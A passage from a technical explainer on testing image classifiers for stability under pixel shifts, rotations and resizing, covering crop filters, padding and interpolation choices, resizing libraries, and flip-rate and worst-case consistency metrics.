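People did much better on the same pairs. Srivastava and colleagues picked 40 regions that a network classified correctly and the slightly smaller versions that it got wrong, then showed each set to a separate group of 20 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People's success rates on the two sets differed by 14.5 percent on average, while the network's confidence in the true class differed by 56 percent.

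The comparison is loose because one figure is a rate of correct answers and the other a level of confidence. People also chose among ten broad categories, which is far easier than choosing among 1,000 classes. On the other hand, if the 14.5 is an average of absolute differences, much of it is noise, because with 20 people per group and success rates around 80 percent, chance alone would produce a gap of about ten points. The change may hardly have affected people's accuracy.

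Srivastava and colleagues also ran the networks on six of the photographs that Ullman and colleagues had used. People had 5.3 minimal images per photograph and the networks had 13.4. The human count may be too low, because people saw only the crops that the branching search reached, while the networks classified every region. The difference in location is more convincing. People's minimal images sat on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, while the networks' often consisted mostly of background. The two sets of locations overlapped by less than 6 percent on every photograph.

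A network can name an object correctly from a region that hardly shows it. If the crop window moves off an eagle and the classifier still outputs "eagle", the invariance test counts as passed, although the classifier may have relied only on the sky.

Shifting an image by cropping moves the object within the frame and also changes what is visible at the edges. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues separated these two effects by training small networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of pooling. They first shrank images to 12 pixels and moved them around on a black background, so that nothing left the frame. With little pooling, 75 percent of one-pixel moves changed the answer, compared with only 10 percent with pooling over the whole image. When they instead moved a 12-pixel window across the image, more pooling helped only slightly, and about 65 percent of the windows remained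 fragile.

Pooling can make a network insensitive to a pattern's position, but it can't restore a pattern that has left the window. The networks were small and the windows tiny, so the percentages don't carry over to modern classifiers. But a modern classifier can still pass a test that moves an intact object and fail one that moves the frame and cuts off part of the object.

### Which windows contain the whole object

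The simplest way to keep the object in the frame is to require that its bounding box stay inside the window. ImageNet's validation images come with bounding boxes, so a program can check this before running the classifier.

Take a photograph that measures 256 by 256 pixels after resizing, and a window of 224 by 224. The window's left edge can stand at any column from 0 to 32, which makes 33 positions, and its top edge has 33 positions as well. That gives 33 × 33 = 1,089 crops. The leftmost window covers columns 0 to 223 and the rightmost covers columns 32 to 255. Only columns 32 to 223 lie in both, and every window in between contains them too. The same goes for the rows. An object is therefore whole in all 1,089 crops only if its box lies in the central 192 by 192 pixels. For a photograph of side $N$ and a window of side $W$, the width of this safe core is

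$$N - 2(N - W) = 2W - N$$

Most photographs aren't square, and the core shrinks quickly as the longer side grows. The terrier photograph is 341 by 256 pixels after resizing, so its core is only 2 × 224 − 341 = 107 pixels wide. A 16:9 photograph becomes 455 pixels wide and has no core, because the leftmost and rightmost windows don't overlap.

Suppose the terrier's box runs from column 89 to column 225 and from row 61 to row 218. The dog is 137 pixels wide and can't fit into a core of 107, so a strict filter would discard the photograph. But the tester can keep it and restrict the window instead. If $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the first and last columns of the box, the window's left edge $a$ has to satisfy

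$$x_1 - W + 1 \le a \le x_0$$

For the terrier, this allows every $a$ from 2 to 89. All 33 vertical positions contain the dog's full height, so 88 × 33 = 2,904 of the 3,894 possible crops show the whole dog. The standard central crop has its left edge at about column 58, so the window can move 56 pixels to the left but only 31 to the right before cutting off part of the dog.

Setting the range of crops separately for each photograph keeps more photographs in the test but tests them unequally, because a classifier has more chances to fail on a photograph with 2,904 valid crops than on one with 200. A tester who reports the worst result over all crops should therefore use the same range for every photograph, even though this excludes some of them.

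A smaller range of shifts excludes fewer photographs. If the window moves by at most $k$ pixels in each direction from the centre, the core is $W - 2k$ pixels wide, which is 214 pixels when $W = 224$ and $k = 5$. For the 24-pixel shifts that Engstrom and colleagues applied to 299-pixel images, the object would have to lie in the central 251 pixels.

The range in this formula has to include every image that the analysis needs, which may be more than the shifts being tested. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that moving the crop shifts an image as long as the window stays inside the original photograph. Its analysis also needed shifted copies of the shifted images, so a maximum shift of three pixels required windows up to nine pixels away. A 256-pixel photograph has 16 pixels to spare on each side of the central crop, which would limit such an analysis to shifts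 of five pixels.

### What the filter throws away

A box filter removes large objects and objects near the edge. The table roughly shows how strongly size matters, assuming a 256 by 256 pixel photograph and a square box that is equally likely to lie anywhere in it. The percentages are calculated from geometry, not measured on ImageNet.

| Side of the box | Share of the photograph | Whole in the central crop | Whole for shifts of up to 5 pixels | Whole in all 1,089 crops |
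|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 6% | 70% | 61% | 45% |
| 128 pixels | 25% | 57% | 45% | 25% |
| 160 pixels | 39% | 45% | 32% | 12% |
| 192 pixels | 56% | 26% | 13% | 0.02% |

Real survival rates are higher, because photographer bias puts most objects near the centre. The problem is that larger objects survive less often. Under the strictest filter, an object that takes up 6 percent of the photograph is nearly four times as likely to survive as one that takes up 39 percent. No object wider or taller than 192 pixels survives, which rules out ordinary ImageNet photographs such as one filled by a dog's face.

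The size of the objects in the test images can change which model looks better. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how the network rescales its internal signals. The version with group normalisation was more accurate on smaller objects, and the version with batch normalisation was more accurate on objects that took up at least 40 percent of the image. Keeping only photographs with small objects therefore favours the group normalisation version. The comparison didn't test whether small objects also make a classifier's answers less stable under shifts.

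The filter also removes more photographs from some classes than from others. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) describe how the way people compose photographs gives each class typical object positions and sizes, and report that these biases can affect how much a model relies on the background. A class photographed mostly in close-up may almost vanish from the filtered set, while a class of small things in open landscapes stays nearly complete. The tester should therefore count the remaining photographs in each class. It also helps to report accuracy on these photographs before shifting, since accuracy after shifting is hard to compare with a published figure that covers all 50,000.

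A 2024 test of large models used a box filter despite these drawbacks, which is reasonable for a test of small shifts. Without the filter, some pictures may have wrong labels, which are harder to correct for afterwards than a skewed sample.

The unshifted picture needs the same check because, as the table's third column suggests, the central crop can also cut into the object. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that classifiers often recognise photographs they got wrong in the standard central crop once a different zoom changes the framing. If the reference crop cuts off half the dog and the shifted crop restores it, a good classifier should change its answer.

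### Masks for rotated and partly hidden objects

A segmentation mask marks the individual pixels that belong to the object. For shifts and upright crops it adds nothing to a tight box when the only requirement is that the whole object stays in the frame, because the outermost pixels of the object define the box. Masks become useful once the tester also rotates the picture. A box of width $w$ and height $h$ that turns by an angle $\theta$ needs a frame at least

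$$w\,|\cos\theta| + h\,|\sin\theta|$$

pixels wide. Consider a round clock, 180 pixels across, in the middle of a 224-pixel frame. After a turn of 30 degrees its box needs 246 pixels and sticks out of the frame, so a box filter rejects the picture. The clock itself is still 180 pixels across and entirely in view, as the mask would confirm.

A mask also shows how much of a partly hidden object is still visible. If a flute lies diagonally across the picture, most of its bounding box is background, so a crop might contain half of the box but very little of the flute.

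Kurscheidt and Hein (2022), in *Lost in Translation*, built a test on such masks. They presented it at ICML's *Shift happens*, a workshop on new test datasets at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their complaint about earlier work on shifts and rotations was that it hadn't ensured that the object stayed fully in the image, and that it had introduced artefacts at the borders. They took the masks from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-by-pixel outlines. For each photograph they searched for a combination of shift and rotation that made the classifier go wrong, under two conditions. The object had to remain completely visible, and the picture had to contain no black filler pixels. If $M$ is the set of the object's pixels, $V$ the region of the photograph that the classifier sees and $P$ the whole photograph, the conditions come to

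$$M \subseteq V \subseteq P$$

The first part protects the label and the second keeps the picture natural. These aims conflict, which is why Kurscheidt and Hein also allowed a zoom. A square window of side $s$ rotated by $\theta$ takes up $s(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$ pixels of the photograph's height. At 10 degrees, a 224-pixel window needs about 260 pixels, more than the 256 available, so the window must shrink slightly even for this small rotation. At 30 degrees, the largest window that fits has a side of 187 pixels. Enlarging it to 224 makes the object look about 20 percent bigger, so an object that fitted comfortably in the standard crop may no longer fit.

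Kurscheidt and Hein observed a consistent drop in accuracy across a large set of classifiers. Their result rules out the two easiest explanations, a missing object and an unnatural black border. The result dates from 2022 and describes the classifiers of that time. They searched for the worst case, so a random shift of the same size would do less harm. Where a zoom was necessary, a failure can't be attributed to the rotation alone, because the zoom also changed the object's size. Classifying the zoomed picture without the rotation as well could separate the two effects.

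### When something else is in view

A box or mask around the labelled object doesn't account for the other things in the picture. Yun and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, both ImageNet classes. If the window slides towards the barn, "barn" becomes a reasonable answer even though the whole ox is still in the frame. Shen and Savvides (2020), in *MEAL V2*, show a photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, in which a person takes up more of the picture than the fish. ImageNet has no general class for people, so a crop that shows only the person has no correct answer.

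One remedy is to give each photograph a set of acceptable classes. Researchers have done this for ImageNet's validation photographs, and a classifier then scores a point if its answer is anywhere in the set:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\arg\max f(x_n) \in y_n\big)$$

Here $y_n$ is the set of classes for photograph $x_n$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. An invariance test can also use such sets, and treat a change from "ox" to "barn" as harmless if the photograph's set contains both. But the sets are slow to make, and Yun and colleagues note that five experts needed more than three months to label 2,000 images.

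Yun and colleagues' own method, ReLabel, gets its labels from a strong classifier trained on a much larger collection of images. They removed the step that averages the classifier's responses over the whole picture, so it outputs a grid of 15 by 15 cells, each with a score for every class. The label for any crop is the average over the cells it covers. When crops did not overlap the object's box, the highest class score in their labels averaged below 0.6, which is at least some sign that the object is missing.

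ResNet-50 reached 78.9 percent accuracy with these labels, against 77.5 percent with the originals. It reached 78.5 percent when Yun and colleagues kept several classes per label but gave every crop of a photograph the same label, and 78.4 percent when they gave each crop its own label with only one class. With machine-made labels that had neither feature, accuracy stayed at 77.5 percent. Giving each crop its own label therefore added 0.9 points when labels held one class and 0.4 points when they held several.

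The method is fast enough for a tester to adopt, since covering all 1.28 million training photographs took about ten hours on a graphics processor. A tester could use the grid to find crops in which the leading class differs from the photograph's label, and then have people check those crops. Relying on the machine alone is riskier, because it is itself an image classifier and may fail on the same shifts as the classifier under test.

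A set of acceptable classes for the whole photograph can also let errors through. If the crop leaves out the ox and shows a barn, a classifier that still answers "ox" would pass, because "ox" is in the set. The tester can catch this by also checking the ox's bounding box against the crop.

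## Producing the shifted, rotated or rescaled image

Once the tester has chosen a shift that keeps the object in view, a program has to produce the shifted image and fill the empty strip at one edge. Each way of filling the strip gives a slightly different test.

### Filling the gap that a shift leaves

A crop shift moves the cropping window over a larger photograph, so real scene fills the strip. In their 2024 paper *Lost in Translation*, which shares its title with Kurscheidt and Hein's test, Shifman and Weiss explain that turning a camera slightly about its optical centre has the same effect. Part of the scene leaves on one side and new scene enters on the other. If a picture is 256 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree view, one pixel near the middle corresponds to a turn of about a quarter of a degree. In a 224-pixel picture, a one-pixel shift replaces 0.4 percent of the picture with new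 scene, and a ten-pixel shift replaces 4.5 percent.

Placing the photograph on a black canvas avoids that loss, but shrinking it to leave room for movement removes detail. With its shorter side at 100 pixels, the terrier photograph measures 133 by 100 and covers about a quarter of a 224-pixel canvas. The dog is then roughly 54 pixels wide and 62 high. Some testers instead keep the photograph at full size and paint the empty strip black. This still loses the columns at the other edge, and it adds a black bar that widens with the shift, so the classifier may be reacting to the bar.

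Inpainting replaces the black area with an estimate. Azulay and Weiss used a simple version that fills each black pixel with a weighted average of nearby picture pixels. It removes the hard black edge but leaves a smear that no lens would produce. A reflected border fills the area with a mirror image of the pixels next to the edge. In the central crop of the terrier photograph, the dog begins about 31 pixels from the left edge, so the mirrored strip shows only lawn until the shift reaches about that size, and larger shifts duplicate part of the dog. Reflection is therefore reasonable for small shifts of centred objects. Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether the choice of padding affected their results.

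In a cyclic shift, the pixels pushed out on one side reappear on the other. No pixel values are lost, which makes the shift mathematically convenient, and some networks can guarantee the same answer under it. But the left and right edges of the original image meet in a visible seam, and an object pushed partly past an edge is split in two. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) acknowledge in *Alias-Free ViT* that cyclic shifts can leave unnatural artefacts unless the image is a repeating pattern, so they also tested crop shifts.

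### The one-pixel experiment of 2019

In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss compared four ways of rendering shifted or resized images on six pretrained networks, three from the Keras library (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2) and three from the PyTorch library (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). They tested each network on 1,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set, making two pictures from each photograph that differed by one pixel in position or size.

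The crop protocol cuts a random square out of the photograph, much as in training, resizes it to the network's input size, and then moves the square one pixel diagonally to make the second picture. The black canvas protocol shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, puts it at a random place on a black canvas, and moves it by one pixel. The inpainting protocol does the same but fills in the area around the photograph instead of leaving it black. The rescaling protocol keeps the photograph in place on the black canvas and enlarges it by one pixel, for instance from 100 to 101.

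They counted prediction flips and measured the mean absolute change in the probability the network gave its original first choice. The second measure shows whether the flips come only from near-ties, in which the probability may change by as little as 0.01.

| Network | Package | Flips, crop | Flips, black canvas | Mean change, crop | Mean change, black canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.060 |
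| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |

With 1,000 photographs, the rates near 6 percent are uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, and those between 20 and 30 percent by nearly 3 points. The two crop figures for VGG16 therefore don't differ reliably, but the two for ResNet50 do. The packages supply separately trained copies of ResNet50, so models with the same architecture name can have different flip rates.

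Azulay and Weiss applied one fixed kind of change to every photograph instead of searching for a damaging shift, so the rates describe chance failures rather than the effect of an attack. The two pictures in each pair were so alike that the correct answer must be the same for both, even where a random crop had missed the object. A change in the prediction is therefore an inconsistency whatever the right label is.

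The crop and black canvas columns don't measure quite the same movement. In the crop protocol, as Azulay and Weiss describe it, the square moves before it is resized. If the square spans the full 375-pixel height of the terrier photograph, a one-pixel shift becomes 0.6 of a pixel at the network's input. If the square is 122 pixels wide, the same shift becomes 1.8 pixels. On the black canvas, the shift is exactly one input pixel.

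The networks in the table are several generations old. In 2024, Shifman and Weiss repeated the crop version of the test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this time moving the window after resizing. ResNet-50 changed its prediction on 5.5 percent of them, close to the 2019 PyTorch figure. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, changed its prediction on 2.1 percent, and DINOv2, a large vision transformer, on 2.4 percent.

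### Pictures that the networks never saw in training

One objection is that training never included small photographs surrounded by black. Azulay and Weiss reply that a fully invariant network would handle them anyway.

The crop protocol is a better answer to the objection that nobody needs full invariance, because it makes images the same way as training does, and the classifier's answer still changed for between 5 and 14 percent of them. Azulay and Weiss also varied the size of the image on the canvas. When the image nearly filled the frame, at around 220 pixels, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the answer about 10 percent of the time. At around 100 pixels, the rate rose to about 30 percent for the more modern networks. Unfamiliar framing therefore accounts for much of the black canvas figure, but the rate is still substantial without it.

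Under the crop protocol too, predictions hardly ever changed for photographs that closely resembled training photographs, but they changed nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical ones.

In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021), Petrini, Favero and colleagues argued that these experiments either used transformed images with very different statistics from the training set or cropped the image. Neither kind of image could show what they wanted to know, which was whether networks become stable to diffeomorphisms. A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that can be undone because it neither tears the image nor loses any of it, so a crop is not one.

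Their alternative keeps the frame fixed and pushes the inside of the picture around. If $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical positions, both running from 0 to 1, each point moves horizontally by

$$\tau_u = \sum_{i^2 + j^2 \le c^2} C_{ij} \sin(i\pi u)\sin(j\pi v)$$

and vertically by a second sum of the same form. The $C_{ij}$ are random numbers with mean zero and variance $T/(i^2+j^2)$, so $T$ sets the size of the movement and $c$ sets how fine the ripples can be. The sines are zero at the edges, so the frame never moves, nothing leaves the picture and no gap needs filling.

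Petrini and colleagues compared the resulting change in the network's output with the change caused by random noise $\eta$ of the same overall strength:

$$R_f = \frac{\langle \lVert f(\tau x) - f(x) \rVert^2 \rangle}{\langle \lVert f(x+\eta) - f(x) \rVert^2 \rangle}$$

Here $f$ is the network's output scores, and the angle brackets denote a median over images and random draws. $R_f$ was about 1 before training, and training generally lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in strong architectures. Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, so a network with $R_f = 0.04$ would misclassify about 4 percent of images.

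The objection is fair for the black canvas. It is technically right about crops too, but part of the scene also leaves the frame when a real camera moves, so a test of camera movement has to include that loss. The fixed-frame deformation can't replace a shift test, because it stretches some parts of the scene and squeezes others. Its results also can't contradict the flip rates. If 5 percent of images flip, the median image does not, so a network can have a low $R_f$ and still fail the one-pixel test.

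### Moving by less than a pixel

A whole-pixel shift copies existing values, but a half-pixel shift needs values at positions between the pixels. Interpolation estimates them, and the common bilinear method takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels. For a horizontal shift by a fraction $d$ of a pixel, the new value is

$$x'[n] = (1-d)\,x[n] + d\,x[n+1]$$

Averaging blurs the image. If the image has black and white stripes one pixel wide, the formula multiplies their contrast by $|1-2d|$. A shift of a sixth of a pixel keeps two thirds of the contrast, a shift of half a pixel turns the stripes uniform grey, and a shift of a full pixel leaves them sharp. If the classifier's answer changes at a half-pixel shift, the cause may therefore be the blur rather than the movement. The tester can check this by comparing shifts of 0.5 and 1.5 pixels, because the two shifted images have the same blur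 and differ in position by exactly one pixel.

Sinc interpolation computes each pixel from a weighted sum of many more pixels. It preserves fine detail but produces ripples beside sharp edges. Michaeli and Soudry used it for fractional cyclic shifts. To move a picture by 16.5 pixels, they doubled its size, shifted it by 33 pixels and halved it. For a more realistic version, they took a 226-pixel crop and shifted it bilinearly in steps of a sixth of a pixel, up to one pixel. The spare pixel on each side filled the edges with real image content, which avoided edge artefacts.

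The models ranked differently under crop shifts and bilinear shifts, so a ranking from one test can't substitute for a ranking from the other. A plain vision transformer, ViT-Base, lost more accuracy than any other model under worst-case crop shifts, but under bilinear shifts it beat XCiT, Swin and CvT, three transformers that borrow ideas from convolutional networks. Interpolation may not fully explain the difference, because the crop shifts went up to six pixels and the bilinear shifts only up to one.

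Petrini and colleagues also tried two interpolation methods for their deformations. The two methods gave different results when the typical displacement was well below a pixel, but agreed once it reached about one pixel. Tests of very small movements therefore partly measure the effect of the interpolation method.

### Rotation and its corners

Rotation leaves a gap at each of the four corners. Suppose a square picture with sides of length 1 turns by an angle $a$ about its centre, and the software cuts the result to the old frame. The four corners of the picture stick out of the frame, and the four corners of the frame are empty. By symmetry, all eight of these pieces are right-angled triangles of the same size. If $h$ is the longest side of each triangle, the shorter sides are $h \sin a$ and $h \cos a$. One side of each length lies along every edge of the frame, so

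$$h\,(1 + \sin a + \cos a) = 1$$

The share of the picture that stays in the frame is the whole square minus four triangles:

$$1 - 2h^2 \sin a \cos a = \frac{2}{1 + \sin a + \cos a}$$

Rotating a square image by 30 degrees within a frame of the same size leaves about 85 percent of the frame covered. In a 224-pixel frame, each empty corner is a triangle with shorter sides of 47 and 82 pixels, large enough to affect a classifier's prediction.

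To avoid filler, the tester can crop a smaller upright square from inside the rotated image. For a rotation by angle $a$, the largest such square has a side $1/(\sin a + \cos a)$ times the original, so enlarging it to the original size magnifies the content by a factor of $\sin a + \cos a$.

| Angle | Picture kept in the old frame | Side of the largest crop without filler | Zoom needed |
|---|---|---|---|
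| 5° | 96.0% | 92.3% | 1.08 |
| 10° | 92.7% | 86.3% | 1.16 |
| 15° | 89.9% | 81.6% | 1.22 |
| 30° | 84.5% | 73.2% | 1.37 |
| 45° | 82.8% | 70.7% | 1.41 |

Avoiding black corners removes more of the picture than accepting them. At a rotation of 30 degrees, a crop that avoids them keeps only 54 percent of the picture's area. Kurscheidt and Hein were able to use a zoom of about 1.2 at that angle by using pixels from the margin around the standard crop.

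A third option is a circular mask, which blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, in both the upright and rotated pictures. The circle keeps 78.5 percent of the frame at every angle, so the border looks the same throughout the test. But the mask also makes the upright reference picture look unusual, which may lower the classifier's accuracy even before any rotation.

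Except at quarter turns, rotation also blurs the image unevenly, because some new pixels fall almost exactly on old ones and stay sharp while others fall halfway between and lose detail. One way to check the software is to undo the transformation and compare the result with the original. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, rotated a picture by 15 degrees, shifted it by a fraction of a pixel and reversed both steps. His own operators, which assume a known camera blur, recovered the picture almost to the limit of numerical precision. As he notes, this round trip tests whether the arithmetic is consistent, not whether the picture matches what a real camera would record.

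### Two programs, one resize, different pictures

Nearly every test shrinks the image at some point, and programs differ in how they do it. Each new pixel should average all the old pixels it replaces. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that Pillow, a common Python image library, widens its averaging filter as the reduction grows, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch used a fixed width by default at the time. When a drawn circle was shrunk eightfold, the fixed-width results looked much as if the software had kept only every eighth pixel. This distortion, called aliasing, occurs when a signal is sampled too coarsely to capture its fine detail.

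This matters more for larger reductions. When the terrier photograph shrinks from 375 to 256 pixels in height, a fixed bilinear filter still uses every pixel. When it shrinks to 100, each new pixel stands for about 14 old ones but the filter uses only four of them, ignoring about 72 percent of the photograph. At a height of 101 pixels, the filter uses a different set. If a tester uses such a filter to enlarge a picture by one pixel, some of the flips may come from the resizing.

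The documentation of PyTorch's *Resize* function once included a warning that Pillow images and PyTorch's own image arrays gave different results, possibly enough to affect a network's performance significantly. Version 0.17 of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, made the averaging step the default for both, so an old test script can produce different images after an update.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, measured how resizing and decoding software affects accuracy. They tested networks trained on images resized with Pillow's bilinear method on ImageNet validation images resized with that and other methods. ResNet-50 scored 77.4 percent with Pillow's bilinear method, 78.0 with OpenCV's bilinear method and 76.7 with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method, which copies the closest pixel. The accuracy of MobileNetV2-0.5, a very small network,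 varied by two points across the methods. The program used to decode the stored image file mattered much less. ResNet-50's scores with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg were within 0.03 points of each other.

Differences in accuracy understate how much the choice of image library affects an invariance test, because answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong. In an artificial example, Wang and colleagues shrank a 6 by 6 pixel pattern to 3 by 3 with the nearest-neighbour method. Pillow returned an entirely black picture and OpenCV an entirely white one, because the two libraries round positions differently. If a tester makes the original with one library and the transformed copy with another, the count of changed answers will include the effects of such differences.

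### The order of the steps

Resizing an image in two steps generally gives a different result from resizing it once. Shocher traces this to the filters. If the camera's blur has a variance of $\kappa$ in squared pixels, a photograph taken at half the magnification would have a blur of $4\kappa$ in the original pixels. Software that halves the image's width and height should therefore add $3\kappa$. If it uses a Gaussian filter with the camera's blur and stretches it in the usual way, it adds $4\kappa$, for a total of $5\kappa$. A second halving adds another $16\kappa$, for a total of $21\kappa$, while a single reduction to a quarter gives only $17\kappa$. If the software adds the correct amount of blur at each step, both methods give $16\kappa$.

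This calculation assumes a Gaussian blur, which no real lens has exactly, but the effect also appears in practice. Shocher reduced 50 crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels, either directly or in two to five steps. With standard libraries, a classifier's top predictions changed with the number of steps. With his own filters, the number of steps made almost no difference. He did not test whether the predictions became more accurate.

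For a shift test, the tester should resize the photograph first and then move the crop window. If the window moves one pixel sideways over a photograph already at its final size, 223 of the 224 columns are exact copies of columns in the original crop. If the window moves before resizing, the software recalculates the whole picture, and most pixel values change slightly.

When rotating an image, it helps to apply all the changes in one step from the original photograph. Rotating at full resolution and shrinking afterwards also hides much of the interpolation blur. The order of rotation and translation matters too. If a picture turns by 30 degrees about the centre of the frame and then moves 24 pixels to the right, its centre ends up 24 pixels to the right. In the reverse order, its centre ends up about 21 pixels to the right and 12 up or down, depending on the direction of rotation.

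Saving the transformed image as a JPEG can change it again. Parmar and colleagues found that JPEG compression, though designed to be hard to see, can disturb the features a network extracts. Passing the image straight to the classifier or saving it in a lossless format such as PNG avoids this.

### Choosing a rendering

The best way to render the transformed image depends on what a change in the classifier's prediction is meant to show. The right-hand column of the table gives the image to compare it with, which should differ from the transformed image only in the change being tested.

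| Purpose | Rendering | Picture to compare against |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a slightly different camera position | Crop shift by whole pixels, after resizing, with the object inside every window | Central crop from the same resized photograph |
| Testing position alone, with nothing entering or leaving | Black canvas, moved by whole pixels | The same small picture elsewhere on the canvas |
| Checking a network that claims cyclic invariance | Cyclic shift, followed by a crop shift | The unshifted picture in each case |
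| Testing movements below one pixel | Bilinear shift with a spare pixel of scene on every side | A picture with the same fraction of a pixel in its shift |
| Rotating everyday photographs | Crop without filler | Upright crop with the same zoom |
| Rotating satellite or tissue images | Turned window cut from the larger scan | Upright window of the same size from the same place |
| Testing a change of size | Two sizes made directly from the original, with a filter that widens as the picture shrinks | The neighbouring size |

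Satellite and tissue images are the easiest to rotate because they usually come from scans much larger than the network's input, so real content can fill the corners. If only the small tile is available, the circular mask is the better choice for large angles. For small shifts of photographs that have no margin left, a reflected border will do if the object is well away from the edge.

Before counting any flips, the tester should run the code with a shift of zero pixels or a rotation of zero degrees and compare the classifier's predictions with those for the original images, since any flips at that point come from the software.

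## Searching the range and scoring the classifier

The tester runs the classifier on each original photograph and its changed copies. The score depends on how many copies of each photograph the tester tries and on what counts as a failure. Either choice can change the score by tens of percentage points.

### Four ways of counting

The prediction flip rate is the share of images whose first-choice class changes under one particular transformation $T$, such as a shift of one pixel to the right. For images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

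$$\text{flip rate}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_n)) \neq f(x_n)\big]$$

where the bracket again counts 1 for true and 0 for false. Consistency covers a whole set $S$ of allowed transformations. It is the chance that a transformation drawn at random from $S$ leaves the answer unchanged:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{T \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_n)) = f(x_n)\big]$$

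This equals 1 minus the average flip rate over $S$. Worst-case consistency replaces the average over $S$ with a minimum, so a single changed answer is enough to fail an image:

$$\text{worst-case consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{T \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_n)) = f(x_n)\big]$$

Shifman and Weiss call this adversarial robustness in *Lost in Translation*, because an adversary could choose the shift. Worst-case accuracy compares each answer with the label $y_n$ instead of with the classifier's first answer:

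$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{T \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_n)) = y_n\big]$$

If $S$ includes the option of leaving the image alone, an image that passes the worst-case accuracy test also passes the worst-case consistency test, because all its answers equal the label and therefore each other. Worst-case accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy either. It also has a floor, since at most the images that were wrong to begin with and the images that flip can fail:

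$$\text{worst-case accuracy} \ge \text{accuracy} + \text{worst-case consistency} - 1$$

These limits help when two papers report different measures. If a classifier has 77 percent accuracy and 86 percent worst-case consistency on the same images, its worst-case accuracy lies between 63 and 77 percent.

### Ten photographs and five shifts

In this invented example, every photograph shows a Tibetan terrier (T) or a Lhasa apso (L). The table gives the classifier's prediction for each photograph, unshifted and shifted by 1 to 5 pixels.

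| Photograph | True class | Unshifted | 1 px | 2 px | 3 px | 4 px | 5 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| 5 and 6 | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| 7 | T | T | L | T | T | T | T |
| 8 | T | T | T | T | L | L | T |
| 9 | L | T | L | T | T | L | T |
| 10 | L | T | T | T | T | T | T |

The classifier gets photographs 1 to 8 of the 10 right without a shift, so its accuracy is 80 percent. A one-pixel shift changes its answers for photographs 7 and 9, so the flip rate is 20 percent. Accuracy stays at 80 percent because the answer for photograph 7 becomes wrong and the answer for photograph 9 becomes right.

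Across all five shifts, five of the 50 comparisons with the unshifted answer are flips, so consistency is 90 percent. Photograph 7 flips once, and photographs 8 and 9 flip twice each. The other seven photographs keep their answer throughout, so worst-case consistency is 70 percent. Only the first six are right throughout, so worst-case accuracy is 60 percent.

Photograph 10 raises both consistency figures even though the classifier gets it wrong every time. A program that always output "Tibetan terrier" would score 100 percent on both figures but have an accuracy of 0.1 percent on ImageNet.

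Worst-case accuracy would expose that program, but it mixes two kinds of failure. A score of 60 percent could come from a classifier that is right on 60 percent of images and never changes its answer, or from one that is right on all unshifted images but changes its answer on 40 percent of them when they are shifted. The tester should also report ordinary accuracy on the same images.

All four measures use only the first-choice class, so they miss changes further inside the network. Shifman and Weiss tested for such changes using the list of numbers that a network computes for each image before choosing a class. They used the list to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, then checked whether a shifted copy led to the same picture. Under one-pixel shifts, DINOv2 chose the same class in 97.6 percent of random draws, but the nearest picture stayed the same in only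 84.8 percent. A different nearest picture is harmless for a classifier, but it could matter to a product that uses those numbers for image search.

### The same model under a wider range

A consistency figure says little without its range. The table gives percentages from *Lost in Translation* for crop shifts of ImageNet photographs.

| Shift size in pixels | ResNet-50, consistency | ResNet-50, worst case | DINOv2, consistency | DINOv2, worst case |
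|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 97.6 | 93.5 |
| 3 | 93.1 | 78.2 | 96.7 | 88.5 |
| 5 | 92.4 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 86.3 |
| 9 | 91.6 | 69.8 | 95.9 | 84.2 |

As the shift size grows from one pixel to nine, ResNet-50's consistency falls by 3 points and its worst-case consistency falls by 17. Worst-case consistency falls more because a single failure counts against it, and a wider range includes many more shifts that could cause one. Shifts of up to one pixel in each direction give 8 shifted positions, while shifts of up to nine pixels give 360.

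The flips are also concentrated on certain photographs. If each one-pixel shift independently had a 5.5 percent chance of flipping ResNet-50's answer, 64 percent of photographs would keep the same answer under all eight shifts, but 86.5 percent do.

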